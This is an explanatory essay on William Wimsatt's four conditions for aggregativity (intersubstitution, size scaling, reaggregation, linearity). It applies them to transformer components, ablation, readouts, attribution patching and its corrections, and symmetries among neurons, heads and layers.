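# Aggregativity and emergence in neural network computation

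## Wimsatt's four conditions and the parts of a neural network

A property of a whole is aggregative if it comes from simply pooling what the parts have, so that how the parts fit together makes no difference. The mass of a heap of stones is aggregative because the heap weighs the same however the stones are piled. On the account of the philosopher of science William Wimsatt, every other property of a whole is emergent, meaning that it depends in some way on how the parts are organized. Wimsatt defended this account in outline in *Aggregativity* (1997) and worked it out through cases from electronics and genetics in *Aggregate, composed, and evolved systems* (2006).

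The distinction matters for artificial neural networks, the trained programs behind current language models, because much of the research that tries to explain them studies one part at a time. A researcher switches off one component, measures how much the output changes, and credits the component with that much of the result. These credits add up to the whole if the output is an aggregative property of the components; otherwise, a component's credit depends on what the other components are doing at the time.

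Machine-learning researchers use "emergent" differently from Wimsatt, for abilities that appear only once a model reaches a certain size. In his sense, a small network of fixed size can have emergent properties, and so can a system whose behavior is unsurprising.

### Aggregates, circuits and evolved systems

Wimsatt began from a classification by Richard Levins, a theoretical biologist with whom he taught at the University of Chicago in 1971. In a 1970 essay on complexity, Levins distinguished three kinds of system. In an aggregate system, the properties of the whole are statistics of the properties of the parts, such as a mean or a variance. The average height of a crowd, for example, does not change when people in the crowd jostle one another.

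A composed system resembles an engineer's circuit. Its behavior depends on how its different parts are connected, and no simple statistic of the parts determines it. Still, an engineer can learn everything about each component by studying it alone, because each component changes the signal passing through it but not how the other components respond.

The subsystems of an evolved system developed together and may not be separable in any obvious way. An investigator may even find it hard to decide what the relevant subsystems are.

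Wimsatt argues that much of the quarrel over reductionism comes from treating composed systems as if they were aggregates. The claim that an organism is "nothing but" its genes is of a kind that would suit an aggregate but not a circuit, even though an engineer can explain a circuit completely by its parts. His example is an electronic oscillator. An inductance, a capacitor and a resistor connected in a closed loop with a voltage source form a system that oscillates, although none of the components does so alone. Circuit theory still gives the frequency from the properties of the parts. When the resistance is small, the frequency is close to 1/(2π√(LC)), where L is the inductance and C the capacitance, so one millihenry and one microfarad give about 5,000 cycles a second.

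Wimsatt calls an explanation reductive if it accounts for a system's behavior mechanistically, through the properties of the parts and their interactions. The oscillator has such an explanation, and its oscillation is also, intuitively, a clear case of emergence. Philosophers who define emergence as whatever resists reduction have to deny one or the other. Wimsatt thinks that cases like this are too many and too central to dismiss, so he gives up the definition. He uses "aggregative" as the opposite of "emergent". An aggregative property is reducible too, but *Reductionism and its heuristics* (Wimsatt, 2006) treats it as a degenerately simple case of reduction, with no mechanism to describe because the organization of the parts doesn't matter.

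The drawback of this move is that it makes emergence very common. Wimsatt concedes that a critic could fairly call his notion weak, since it covers almost every property except the conserved quantities of physics. He replies that it matches how most scientists he knows talk, and that anyone who wants a stronger notion will still need this one for ordinary cases. He also cares less about the label than about the different ways a property can fail to be aggregative, which his four conditions distinguish.

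### The four conditions

The conditions concern a composition function, an equation that gives a property of the system from the properties of its parts. For a system S with parts s₁ to sₘ, each of which has properties p₁ to pₙ, Wimsatt's formula comes to this:

P(S) = F{[p₁, …, pₙ(s₁)], [p₁, …, pₙ(s₂)], …, [p₁, …, pₙ(sₘ)]}

For the heap of stones, P is the mass of the heap, the only relevant property of each stone is its mass, and F is addition. P is aggregative for this division of the system into parts if it meets all of the following conditions.

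1. **Intersubstitution.** The property stays the same when someone rearranges the parts, or exchanges any number of them for the same number of parts from a relevant equivalence class. The algebraic analogue is commutativity: a + b = b + a.
2. **Size scaling.** The property stays qualitatively similar under the addition or removal of parts. It is either identical or, if it is a quantity, different only in value. The analogue is that the composition functions form a class one can generate recursively: a single rule leads from the function for n − 1 parts to the function for n.
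3. **Reaggregation.** The property stays the same when someone takes the system apart and puts it together again in different groupings. The analogue is associativity: (a + b) + c = a + (b + c).
4. **Linearity.** No cooperative or inhibitory interactions among the parts affect the property. Wimsatt gives no algebraic analogue for this one.

Each condition has standard examples of systems that fail it. Kistler's *The Material Mind*, a book on emergence and the mind, uses DNA to illustrate the first. Whether a cell expresses a gene depends on where the gene sits relative to a control sequence, so moving the gene changes the result. An arch fails the second condition because removing one stone makes it fall down. For the fourth, Wimsatt and Kistler both use hemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in blood. Its four subunits take up and release oxygen more efficiently together than they would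 separately, in comparison with the single-unit hemoglobin of the lamprey.

Wimsatt also drew up a table of examples with a verdict under each condition. Some of its rows are these:

| Property of the whole | Parts | Intersubstitution | Size scaling | Reaggregation | Linearity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass | any | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Volume | any | restricted | yes | yes | no |
| Critical mass of fissionable material | pieces of the material | yes, restricted | no | yes | no |
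| Frequency of a type of egg or sperm | genes | no | no | no | yes |
| Frequency of a type of egg or sperm | chromosomes | yes | no | no | yes |

Mass is the only case he accepts as truly aggregative. Volume looks as though it ought to behave in the same way, but it doesn't when the parts dissolve in one another or pack together. Salt and water make a solution that takes up less room than the salt and the water did separately, and sand poured into a jar of marbles adds much less than its own volume. (Wimsatt says that the solution takes up less room than the water alone, which is doubtful for table salt; the example doesn't need it.)

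Wimsatt sees close connections between intersubstitution and reaggregation, and between size scaling and linearity, so he grants in a note that the conditions may not all be separately necessary for aggregativity. He thinks that together they are sufficient, and he invites additions.

The overlap is only partial, and Kistler's example of a quartz crystal shows why it would be a mistake to rely on one condition. The crystal is transparent and has a characteristic shape. Its molecules have neither property, so both look emergent. Yet the crystal stays transparent if its molecules change places, or if someone adds or removes a few. Kistler concludes that failure of the first three conditions is not necessary for emergence, and that the fourth must be the deciding one. This is compatible with Wimsatt's analysis, in which failing a single condition is enough. Transparency fails the fourth condition,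 linearity, because it depends on how the molecules interact. A property can therefore survive a lot of shuffling and pruning without being aggregative.

Kistler's second complaint is that interaction isn't sufficient for emergence either, since the stones in a heap attract one another by gravity, yet the heap's mass is aggregative. Wimsatt's wording already covers this, because an interaction counts against a property's aggregativity only if it affects that property.

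### A chain of amplifiers

Wimsatt's example is a row of idealized amplifiers. Each multiplies the signal that reaches it by a fixed number, its gain, and the property of the whole is the total gain. Wimsatt writes the gains as letters, but numbers are easier to follow. If four amplifiers have gains of 2, 3, 5 and 4, the composition function is multiplication and the total gain is 120. Reordering them as 4, 2, 5, 3 leaves the total unchanged. Adding a fifth amplifier with a gain of 2 raises the total to 240, while removing the one with a gain of 5 from the original four lowers it to 24. In both cases the whole still has a gain, and the same rule gives its value. Grouping the original four into pairs also leaves the total at 120, since the pairs have gains of 6 and 20.

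Linearity takes more care, because multiplication looks like a plain case of parts boosting one another. Suppose a stage can be bypassed, so that the signal passes it unchanged. Bypassing the stage with a gain of 2 lowers the total from 120 to 60, a loss of 60, and bypassing the stage with a gain of 5 lowers it to 24, a loss of 96. If the losses added, bypassing both stages would lower the total by 156, which is more than the original 120. It actually lowers the total by 108. The interaction term is the effect of removing two parts together minus the sum of the effects of removing each alone. Counting losses as negative, it is −108 + 156, or 48.

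The interaction term vanishes on a logarithmic scale. In decibels, the first stage contributes about 6 and the other about 14, and bypassing both removes 20. This is why Wimsatt counts the chain as linear. He says that the exponent is what matters for the purpose at hand, and that perceived loudness also grows with the exponent. In his view, aggregation can work by addition, multiplication or other operations such as logical disjunction, depending on the property, the theory and the question.

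Wimsatt requires the reason for choosing a scale to come from the theory and the question, as the reason for using decibels comes from acoustics. Otherwise, an investigator could make many interactions disappear by choosing a scale on which the contributions add, and the fourth condition might be too easy to meet. Without such a reason, a finding of linearity or nonlinearity holds only for the chosen measure.

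So far each amplifier has multiplied its input by the same number however large the signal, but real amplifiers have a maximum output. Suppose one amplifier has a gain of 2 but cannot put out more than 6, and a second has a gain of 10 and no such limit. If the limited amplifier comes first, it turns a signal of 1 into 2, and the second turns that into 20. In the other order, the unlimited amplifier puts out 10, which the limited one should double to 20, but its output stops at 6. The same parts and input produce 20 in one order and 6 in the other, so intersubstitution fails. An engineer can still treat the pair as one component, but it no longer has a single gain.

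The example also assumes, less obviously, that all the amplifiers are in series. If the original four are instead arranged as two parallel branches whose outputs add, with 2 and 3 on one branch and 5 and 4 on the other, the total gain is 6 + 20 = 26. Exchanging the 2 with the 3 leaves it at 26, and so does exchanging the two branches, but exchanging the 3 with the 5 gives 10 + 12 = 22. Wimsatt draws several such series-parallel networks to show that parts are interchangeable only within classes that the wiring defines. The original chain's gain seemed not to depend on organization because every rearrangement kept the amplifiers in series.

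### Choosing the parts, and how much error to allow

A property can meet a condition for one decomposition (one way of dividing the system into parts) and fail it for another. Wimsatt thinks this is probably the usual situation. The last two rows of the table give his main example, which a small case can illustrate. Suppose a gene with variants A and a lies right beside a gene with variants B and b on the same chromosome. In one population, half of the chromosomes carry A with B and half carry a with b. In a second population, all four combinations are equally common. Every variant has a frequency of one half in both populations, so multiplying gene frequencies alone gives the same prediction for both, that a quarter of the eggs and sperm carry A with B. This is right for the second population, but the true figure for the first is close to a half.

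Gene frequencies are not enough, because how the genes are packed into chromosomes also matters. Chromosome frequencies do better, and intersubstitution holds for them. But the table still lists failures of size scaling and reaggregation, and Wimsatt goes on to describe further structure, in how chromosomes pass through mating pairs, that violates intersubstitution too. He claims that chromosomes are more aggregative than genes, which is a difference of degree.

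Degrees of aggregativity require a tolerance, the amount of change in the property that still counts as no change. For quantities, Wimsatt proposes replacing each condition with a family of approximate ones that let the property vary by a small amount, ±ε. In the pair of amplifiers with the output limit, the two orders give the same result for any input up to 0.3 and agree to within 10 percent up to an input of one third. At an input of 1, one result is 70 percent below the other. Whether the pair is aggregative therefore depends on the range of signals and the error the user will accept. Someone who tested only weak signals would never notice that the order matters.

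Even mass needs a tolerance. Kistler points out that a solid weighs slightly less than its atoms do separately, because binding releases energy and energy has mass. For a hydrogen molecule the shortfall against two free atoms is a few parts in a billion, which no one weighing stones needs to consider. For a helium nucleus, taken as two protons and two neutrons, it is about 0.8 percent. (Wimsatt allows for this when he notes that physicists now treat mass and energy as a single conserved quantity.)

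A table that Wimsatt adapts from the geneticist Richard Lewontin shows most clearly why aggregative decompositions are desirable. It lists how many independent equations are needed to predict evolution at a single gene in a system of ten genes with two variants each. Each simplifying assumption reduces this number by removing a way in which the arrangement of the parts could matter. With no assumptions, the number is 524,799. If eggs and sperm unite at random, it falls to 1,023. If the variants of different genes are also statistically independent, it falls to 10, and if the genes also do not interact in their effects on fitness, one equation is enough.

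Because of these advantages, investigators will try different decompositions until they find the one that comes closest to meeting the conditions, and they will tend to regard its parts as the natural ones. Wimsatt recommends using the conditions in this search, but he objects when investigators conclude, as they often do, that a powerful decomposition's parts are all that matters. He calls this a functional localization fallacy. He also expects the early theories in any successful reductionist program to overstate how aggregative the system is, because investigators don't yet know enough to distinguish the interactions among its parts and so treat them as all alike. Later, they find more interactions and qualify the early claims, as he thinks happened with the human genome project.

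### The parts of a transformer

A neural network is a program whose behavior depends on a large collection of numbers, its weights. Training sets the weights by repeatedly adjusting all of them to improve a single score, such as how well the network predicts the next word of a text.

Trained networks therefore don't fit neatly into any one of Levins's three kinds. Engineers design the wiring and know it exactly, as with a composed system. But training changes all the parts together, so what each part does develops in response to what the others do. In that respect a trained network is closer to an evolved system, and the units in the wiring diagram may not be the relevant subsystems.

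The smallest unit in the diagram is the **neuron**. It multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed non-linear function. The result is the neuron's activation. One common function leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

A **layer** is a set of units at the same stage of the computation, and its output goes to the next layer. A layer's activations on a given input form a list of numbers, or vector, which one can picture as a point in a space with one axis for each unit.

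Most current language models are transformers, which also have larger parts. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector for each token, called the **residual stream**. In the smallest version of GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI language model that researchers still often study, this vector has 768 numbers. Each component takes a rescaled copy of the stream as input and adds its output to the stream. The stream at any point is the sum of the initial vector and everything earlier components have added. Later components take that sum as input, so a transformer combines the two ways of connecting amplifiers. Its parts add to a common total and also act in series.

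An **attention head** carries information from one token to another. For each token, it computes weights over that token and the ones before it, takes the weighted average of vectors derived from those tokens, and adds the result to the stream. In the sentence "Mary gave the book to John because she had finished it", a head might bring information from "Mary" to the position of "she". The small GPT-2 has 144 heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers.

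Every layer of a standard transformer has attention heads and one **MLP** (multilayer perceptron), which works on each token's vector separately. The MLP has a row of neurons, 3,072 per layer in the small GPT-2, between two tables of weights. The first table turns the stream into inputs for the neurons, and the second turns their activations into a vector that goes back into the stream.

At the end of the network, a table of weights converts the final vector into one score, called a **logit**, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one. These probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so researchers often report the difference between the logit of a correct token and that of an incorrect one.

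Heads, MLPs and neurons can be identified from the network's architecture, but a **feature** is a different sort of part. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers have looked instead for meaningful directions in activation space, each of which is a weighted combination of neurons. "Feature" can mean a direction treated as a unit of what the network represents, or it can mean how far an activation extends along that direction.

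To find features, researchers often train a **sparse autoencoder** (SAE), a second, smaller model that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few learned features. The SAE learns many thousands of directions, but training penalizes it for using more than a few at once. The sum rarely matches the original vector exactly, so a full description of the activation also includes an error term. An SAE thus provides an alternative to neurons for decomposing the same network, much as a genome can be divided into chromosomes or genes.

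**Ablation** means removing a part's contribution while the rest of the network runs as usual. A researcher can set the contribution to zero, to its average over many inputs, or to its value on some other input. These methods can give different results. For example, if a head adds nearly the same vector whatever the text, later components may depend on that vector as a constant. If they do, setting it to zero will do damage, but setting it to its average will do hardly any.

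All four conditions concern a property of the whole, so an experimenter must also choose a number to represent the network's behavior. This number, the **readout**, may be a logit difference, a probability, an accuracy, or a loss (a measure of prediction error). As with gain and decibels, the choice affects whether contributions seem to add. If two components each raise the logit of the right token by 2 relative to the only alternative, adding them one at a time raises the logit difference from 0 to 2 to 4, but raises the probability of the right token from 0.50 to 0.88 to 0.98. Measured by probability, whichever component is added second appears to contribute much less than the first.

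Linearity matters here for reasons similar to those in Lewontin's table. If the effects of the 144 heads on some readout add, 144 single-head ablations are enough to calculate the effect of removing any combination of heads. A model that only adds up individual effects is a first-order model. A pairwise model also has a term for each of the 10,296 pairs of heads. If larger groups interact in ways that the pairwise terms do not capture, there are about 2 × 10⁴³ combinations to consider.

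Wimsatt wrote about circuits, genes and organisms, and no published study appears to test all four of his conditions on a trained network. Researchers whose experiments bear on one condition or another mostly ran them for other reasons, such as making a model smaller or tracing how it solves a task, so matching their results to the conditions is a matter of interpretation. Reordering layers or exchanging heads bears on intersubstitution, but only once someone has said which parts are equivalent. If only exact copies count as equivalent, the exchange can't fail and is uninformative. Wimsatt's own answer on whether the stability of a rock pile meets the condition changes from no to yes under this stricter definition. Under size scaling, a property may change in value but not in kind. If accuracy on a task drops from 80 to 75 percent when a researcher deletes a layer, that looks like a change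 of value. If it drops to the level of guessing, the network has arguably lost the ability altogether, but the condition doesn't specify where a change of value becomes a change of kind.

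## Where a network's arithmetic adds up and where it does not

A transformer's architecture settles part of the linearity question without any experiment. An operation is additive if applying it to a sum gives the same result as applying it to each term and adding the results, so that f(a + b) = f(a) + f(b). When two contributions pass through such an operation together, neither changes the effect of the other. This remains true if the operation also adds a fixed offset, such as the bias in many layers, because changes in the input still produce changes in the output that add. A transformer alternates between additive and non-additive operations.

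### One forward pass

During a forward pass, which is one run of the network from text to prediction, the outputs of the heads and MLPs add up exactly in the residual stream. If a head writes (3, 0) and an MLP writes (0, 4) to a stream with only two numbers, the stream contains (3, 4), and deleting the head's contribution leaves (0, 4).

The next component doesn't receive (3, 4), however, because a normalization step rescales the stream first. In its simplest form, this step divides the vector by its length. The length of (3, 4) is 5, so the next component receives (0.6, 0.8). The head's vector alone would normalize to (1, 0) and the MLP's to (0, 1), which add up to (1, 1). The MLP wrote nothing in the first position, yet its presence lowers the value there from 1 to 0.6. (The version in many recent models differs from this by a constant factor and some learned weights. GPT-2's version also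 subtracts the average of the numbers beforehand, which is an additive step.)

An attention head multiplies the normalized vectors by weight matrices, which is an additive operation. It then multiplies pairs of the resulting vectors to get a score for each token, and the softmax turns the scores into attention weights that sum to one, so one token's weight can rise only if another's falls. Suppose three tokens have values of 1, 1 and 0 and scores of 5, 5 and 0. Their weighted average is 0.997. Lowering either of the first two scores to −5 shifts the weight to the other token with value 1, so the average is still 0.993. Lowering both scores to −5 reduces the average to 0.013, a loss of 0.98, while the two separate losses are only about 0.003 each.

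The MLP has two additive weight matrices with a nonadditive activation function between them. Many newer models also have gates, which multiply one quantity computed from the residual stream by another. After the last layer, the model applies one more normalization, an additive matrix that produces the logits, and a final softmax.

*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) lists what an investigator can treat as a constant to make most of these operations additive. The table below follows that list except for gates, where *RelP* divides the credit equally between the two factors.

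| Operation | Additive? | Additive if this stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Writing to the residual stream | yes | |
| Multiplying by a table of weights | yes | |
| Normalization | no | the number it divides by |
| Attention | no | the attention weights |
| Activation function | no | the factor by which it scales its input |
| Gate | no | one of the two factors |
| Softmax over the logits | no | |

Additive operations can have non-additive effects when the parts work in series. Suppose one head copies a value of 1 from an earlier token and a later head passes that value on to the output. Switching off either head lowers the output by 1, and switching off both also lowers it by 1, although the separate losses add up to 2. Every step is linear, but once one head is off, the other has nothing left to contribute, much as in the chain of amplifiers.

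### AND, OR and XOR from one neuron

A network with a single neuron is enough to produce three kinds of interaction. Its inputs x₁ and x₂ are each 0 or 1, and the neuron computes

h = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1),

where ReLU is the activation function that turns negative numbers into zero. The neuron is active only if both inputs are on, so h is the logical AND of the inputs. Subtracting h from x₁ + x₂ gives OR, which is 1 if at least one input is on. Subtracting it twice gives y = x₁ + x₂ − 2h, which is XOR: 1 if exactly one input is on.

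| x₁ | x₂ | AND: h | OR: x₁ + x₂ − h | XOR: x₁ + x₂ − 2h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Let both inputs start at 1, let removal mean setting an input to 0, and let the effect of a removal be the drop in the readout. The interaction term is then:

[f(1,1) − f(0,0)] − [f(1,1) − f(0,1)] − [f(1,1) − f(1,0)] = f(0,1) + f(1,0) − f(1,1) − f(0,0).

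For AND this is 0 + 0 − 1 − 0 = −1, for OR it is 1 + 1 − 1 − 0 = +1, and for XOR it is 1 + 1 − 0 − 0 = +2. The additive part, x₁ + x₂, contributes nothing to any of them. All of the interaction arises in the one ReLU, and the output weight on h sets its sign and size. (The amplifier example counted losses as negative numbers and arrived at 48. Counting drops as positive, as researchers usually do in ablation work, makes it −48.)

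A negative term indicates cooperation. In the AND network, removing either input while the other is present loses the whole output, so adding the separate drops counts the same loss twice. A positive term can indicate either redundancy or inhibition, which can be distinguished by the separate drops. In the OR network, both drops are 0 because either input can produce the output alone. In the XOR network, both are −1 because each input cancels the other's effect, so removing one raises the output. Under a first-order model, both XOR inputs would appear harmful, and removing them together would be expected to raise y from 0 to 2, but y stays at 0.

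These readings assume that the parts push the readout up. If one part supplies the information that another needs to push the readout down, the two cooperate and the term is still positive. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) reports such pairs in GPT-2. The paper uses the sign convention above for pairs of components, but the opposite convention for a single component's interaction with the rest of the network.

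The measured effect of a part also depends on whether the network starts out working or broken. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, contrast breaking parts of a working network with restoring parts of a broken one. Breaking either input of an AND gate changes the output, but restoring only one does nothing because the other is still missing. The reverse is true of an OR gate, where restoring one input changes the output but breaking one does not. They expect AND-like structures where a later head depends on an earlier one and OR-like structures where a backup head can replace another. A researcher who tests parts one at a time in only one direction will therefore miss the inputs of one kind of gate.

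### Logits, probabilities and accuracy

In the earlier example, two components each add 2 to the logit difference, so the interaction term is 0 in logits. The probability of the right token rose from 0.50 to 0.88 to 0.98, so the interaction term is +0.28 in probability, which makes the components look partly redundant.

If the rest of the network instead favors the wrong token by 4, the two components still add exactly what they added before. But the probability of the right token now falls from 0.50 to 0.12 without one of them and to 0.02 without both, and the term is −0.28, as though they cooperated. If the measure is accuracy, which depends only on whether the right token comes first, the same contributions can act as a pure logic gate. The gate is an AND if the wrong token leads by 3 without the components, because both are needed to overturn the lead, and an OR if it leads by 1, because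 either is enough.

Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most among such measures. They reason that a component adds a vector to the residual stream and the logit difference measures the stream along one direction, so a component can easily shift the difference by a fixed amount. A component cannot easily shift a probability by a fixed amount, because adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. They add that this reasoning holds only up to the final normalization and fails if a component's output depends on the logit difference already in the stream.

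This resembles Wimsatt's treatment of amplifiers. Adding 2 to a logit difference multiplies the odds of the right token by about 7.4, so logits are related to odds as decibels are to gain. The additive residual stream is a reason to prefer logits, as acoustics was for decibels. It is a good reason when studying how the network computes its answer. But when measuring accuracy, or how often the answer is right, the AND and the OR are real.

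### Attribution patching

In activation patching, researchers replace a component's activation with its value on another prompt, such as the same sentence with two names swapped. Each replacement takes its own forward pass. Chinchilla 70B, a DeepMind language model, has 2.7 billion neuron activations on a 1,024-token prompt (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024, *AtP*).

Attribution patching estimates all of these effects from two forward passes and one backward pass, the computation that gives the gradient. The gradient of the readout M tells how fast M changes for a small change in each activation. If a is the original activation and a′ the replacement, the estimated effect is

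∇M · (a′ − a),

the slope multiplied by the distance. This is the first-order term of a Taylor series, and it would be exact if the readout were a straight-line function of the activation. Estimates for components that work in parallel, such as two heads in one layer, simply add, so the method leaves no room for an interaction between them.

In the XOR network, an accurate score for each input does not guarantee an accurate score for both together. When both inputs are 1, lowering either one alone raises y by 1 per unit, so the estimate for removing one input is exactly right. The estimate for removing both is a rise of 2, but y actually stays the same.

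In trained networks, even the individual estimates can be far off. Attention weights are one cause. If two tokens' scores differ by 6, the higher-scoring token gets a weight of 0.9975. The softmax is almost flat there, so when a replacement lowers the difference by 8, the gradient-based estimate of the fall in that weight is 0.02, but the actual fall is 0.88. Kramár and colleagues fix this by recomputing the softmax exactly and using the linear estimate only for what comes after it. They also find false negatives where a component's direct effect nearly cancels its effect through later layers. If the direct effect is 1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.90, overestimating the size of the indirect effect by a tenth shrinks the total from 0.10 to 0.01. To address this, they repeat the estimate with the gradient through one layer at a time set to zero, and average the absolute values of the results.

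Later work traces most of the error to computation downstream of the neuron. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) compare the curvature of a neuron's own activation function with the curvature of the readout as a function of that neuron, which includes everything downstream. The readout's curvature was 2 to 66 times as large, and the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). Corrections based on the neuron's own curvature gave errors above 750 percent, which was worse than no correction.

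Their own method adds the next term of the Taylor series, ½δᵀHδ, where δ is a′ − a and the Hessian H contains the second derivatives of the readout, which describe how fast its slopes change. This takes one additional backward pass. For large replacements, they divide the path from a to a′ into several steps and correct at each. They tested models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters, using the log-probability of the right token as the readout. The table gives some of the average errors on the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. In the name task, the model has to complete a sentence such as "When Anna and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a drink to".

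| Model | Task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Pythia-410M | names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B | facts | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 |

Curvature explains most of the error on the name task in GPT-2 and Llama. In Pythia-410M, the replacement moves activations so far that a single correction overshoots. On factual recall, about half of the range remains unexplained even after five steps. Some of the curvature may come from the readout, since a log-probability levels off as the probability approaches 1.

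Errors of this size affect which parts a researcher selects. One head in GPT-2 that detects repeated tokens has the seventh-largest true effect on the name task, but attribution patching underestimates it by a factor of 4.4 and ranks it 27th. The correction moves it up to 12th.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues take a seemingly opposite approach, making the calculation more linear by holding the quantities in the earlier table constant while tracing the output back to the components. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large on the name task, their scores correlate with activation patching at 0.956, against 0.006 for attribution patching. The divisors and attention weights vary in the real network, so this improvement doesn't mean the network is linear. More likely, the slope at one point poorly predicts how these quantities respond to a large replacement, and ignoring the response causes less error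 than extrapolating it.

In *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, Edin, Csordás and colleagues (2025) also freeze the normalization and adjust the gradient of the softmax. They had noticed that the gradient vanishes for influential attention scores when the softmax can move the weight elsewhere, as it did with the two tokens of value 1. They report state-of-the-art results at finding the subnetworks behind a behavior. However, Zhang and Wang found the method significantly worse than plain attribution patching at estimating the effects of single components in 12 of 13 comparisons, which they attribute to its focus on connections between components.

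The most recent approach uses patterns in the errors to correct the estimates. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that four components accounted for 80 percent of the error in GPT-2. Many errors on a given prompt had the same sign, and a component's error on one prompt tended to recur on others. A few exact measurements can therefore correct many estimates. On single prompts in Gemma-2-9B, this left 17 to 26 percent less error than using the same computing time to check the largest estimates. In two other models, corrections learned from earlier prompts removed 75 to 79 percent of the error in estimates of average effects on factual completion. Because the errors recur across prompts, averaging over more prompts will not eliminate them.

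All these corrections are meant to improve the scores of individual components or connections. The interaction between two components depends on different second derivatives, which describe how the slope for one component changes as the other changes. Zhang and Wang leave these out because the number of computations would grow with the square of the number of components. Even perfect individual scores would still give the wrong answer for the XOR network.

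### Levins's fitness functions

Wimsatt thinks that claims of aggregativity often rest on inferring a global fact from a local approximation. He illustrates the mistake with the Taylor series. Near any one point, a first-order expansion makes a smooth function look linear, but that does not mean all smooth functions are linear.

His main case comes from Levins, who proposed two formulas for the fitness of an organism that meets several environments in turn. If the organism experiences them as an average, its fitness is the sum of its fitnesses in each, weighted by how common each environment is (W = Σ pᵢWᵢ). If it meets them as separate obstacles and has to survive every one, its fitness is a product (W = Π Wᵢ^pᵢ). Neither formula depends on the order of the environments, so fitness looks aggregative in both.

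But for two equally common environments in which the organism has fitnesses of 0.9 and 0.1, the sum gives 0.5 and the product gives 0.3. Sorting an environment that alternates quickly, where the sum applies, into two long stretches, where the product applies, would therefore change the organism's fitness. So order matters, and the approximations used to derive the formulas hide this. Wimsatt imagines a checkerboard with squares 10 meters wide, under air that alternates between 0°C and 50°C from square to square. A water buffalo walking across it is unaffected because its body averages the temperatures to a comfortable 25°C, but a fruit fly dies or suffers badly before it reaches the other side.

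If the two fitnesses had been 0.9 and 0.8, the formulas would have given 0.850 and 0.849, and hardly anyone would have noticed a conflict. Wimsatt writes of such approximations, "The models are aggregative all right, but the phenomena aren't." He concludes that the form of an equation alone cannot establish aggregativity, and that one also has to check the assumptions used to derive it.

Attribution scores add because the method discards whatever does not add, so their additivity is not evidence about the network. Even exact measurements can miss an interaction if the changes to the inputs are small. Suppose the inputs to the one-neuron network can take any value and both start at 3. Lowering either by 1 reduces h from 5 to 4, and lowering both reduces it to 3, so the interaction term is 0. This is the same neuron that computed AND, but the interaction does not appear here because the inputs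 stay well above the neuron's threshold.

Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove a general version of this for activation patching. The interaction between a component and the rest of the network is zero if the downstream function is linear apart from a constant. Otherwise, if that function is smooth, the interaction is at most the product of three numbers: how far the change of prompt moves the component's output, how far it moves everything that bypasses the component, and the function's greatest curvature over that range. Halving both distances reduces this limit to a quarter or less. A researcher who compares two prompts that differ by a single word may therefore find almost no interaction in a network that has a lot of it on prompts that differ more.

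## Rearranging and substituting parts

Wimsatt's intersubstitution condition covers both rearranging a system's parts and exchanging them for equivalent parts. In a neural network, the result depends on whether a part's connections move with it. It also depends on the scale of the parts, because neurons and heads within a layer work in parallel, while layers work in series.

### Neurons and heads

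Reordering the neurons in an MLP doesn't change its output, as long as each neuron keeps its incoming and outgoing weights. Suppose two neurons have activations of 1 and 2 on some input, and the output adds these with weights of 2 and 3, giving 2 × 1 + 3 × 2 = 8. Swapping the neurons gives 3 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 8. This holds for every input and every ordering, so the 3,072 neurons in one MLP of the small GPT-2 have about 10⁹³⁸¹ orderings that compute the same function. *Motion-Compensated Weight Compression* (2026) shows that a whole transformer block's output also stays exactly the same if the reordering affects only the neurons or heads inside the block and the output weights are reordered to match, because the block then adds the same vector to the residual stream.

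The symmetry is exact because the operation only relabels the parts, just as moving an amplifier with its wires still attached does not change the circuit. A real exchange leaves the wiring in place. If the two neurons trade their incoming weights but not their outgoing ones, the output is 2 × 2 + 3 × 1 = 7. For activations u and v and outgoing weights a and b, the exchange lowers the output by (a − b)(u − v), so the output stays the same only if the neurons have the same outgoing weight or the same activation. In the small GPT-2, each neuron has 768 outgoing weights, and all of them would have to match to meet the first condition.

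The heads in a layer read the same stream and their outputs add, so the order in which someone lists them is also irrelevant. *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release* (2025) derives this step by step, again on the condition that the output weights follow the heads. (In many newer models, groups of heads share some of their weights. A head can then trade places only within its group, although whole groups can move.)

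One attention head can't replace another. Suppose one head brings information from "Mary" to the position of "she", and another brings information from the word just before "she". Replacing the second head with a copy of the first would add the information from "Mary" twice and lose the information from the preceding word.

### Two blocks in either order

A layer of a transformer, often called a block, adds an update to the stream and passes on the result. Imagine two blocks with purely linear updates, so that the first turns a vector x into x + W₁x, or (I + W₁)x, where I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. Running the blocks in the two possible orders gives:

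(I + W₂)(I + W₁) = I + W₁ + W₂ + W₂W₁

(I + W₁)(I + W₂) = I + W₁ + W₂ + W₁W₂

The two results share the original vector and both updates, and differ only by W₂W₁ − W₁W₂. The cross term W₂W₁ comes from the second block acting on the first block's update. Matrix multiplication usually depends on order, so even a linear network can fail intersubstitution. The chain of amplifiers passed because gains are single numbers, which give the same product in any order.

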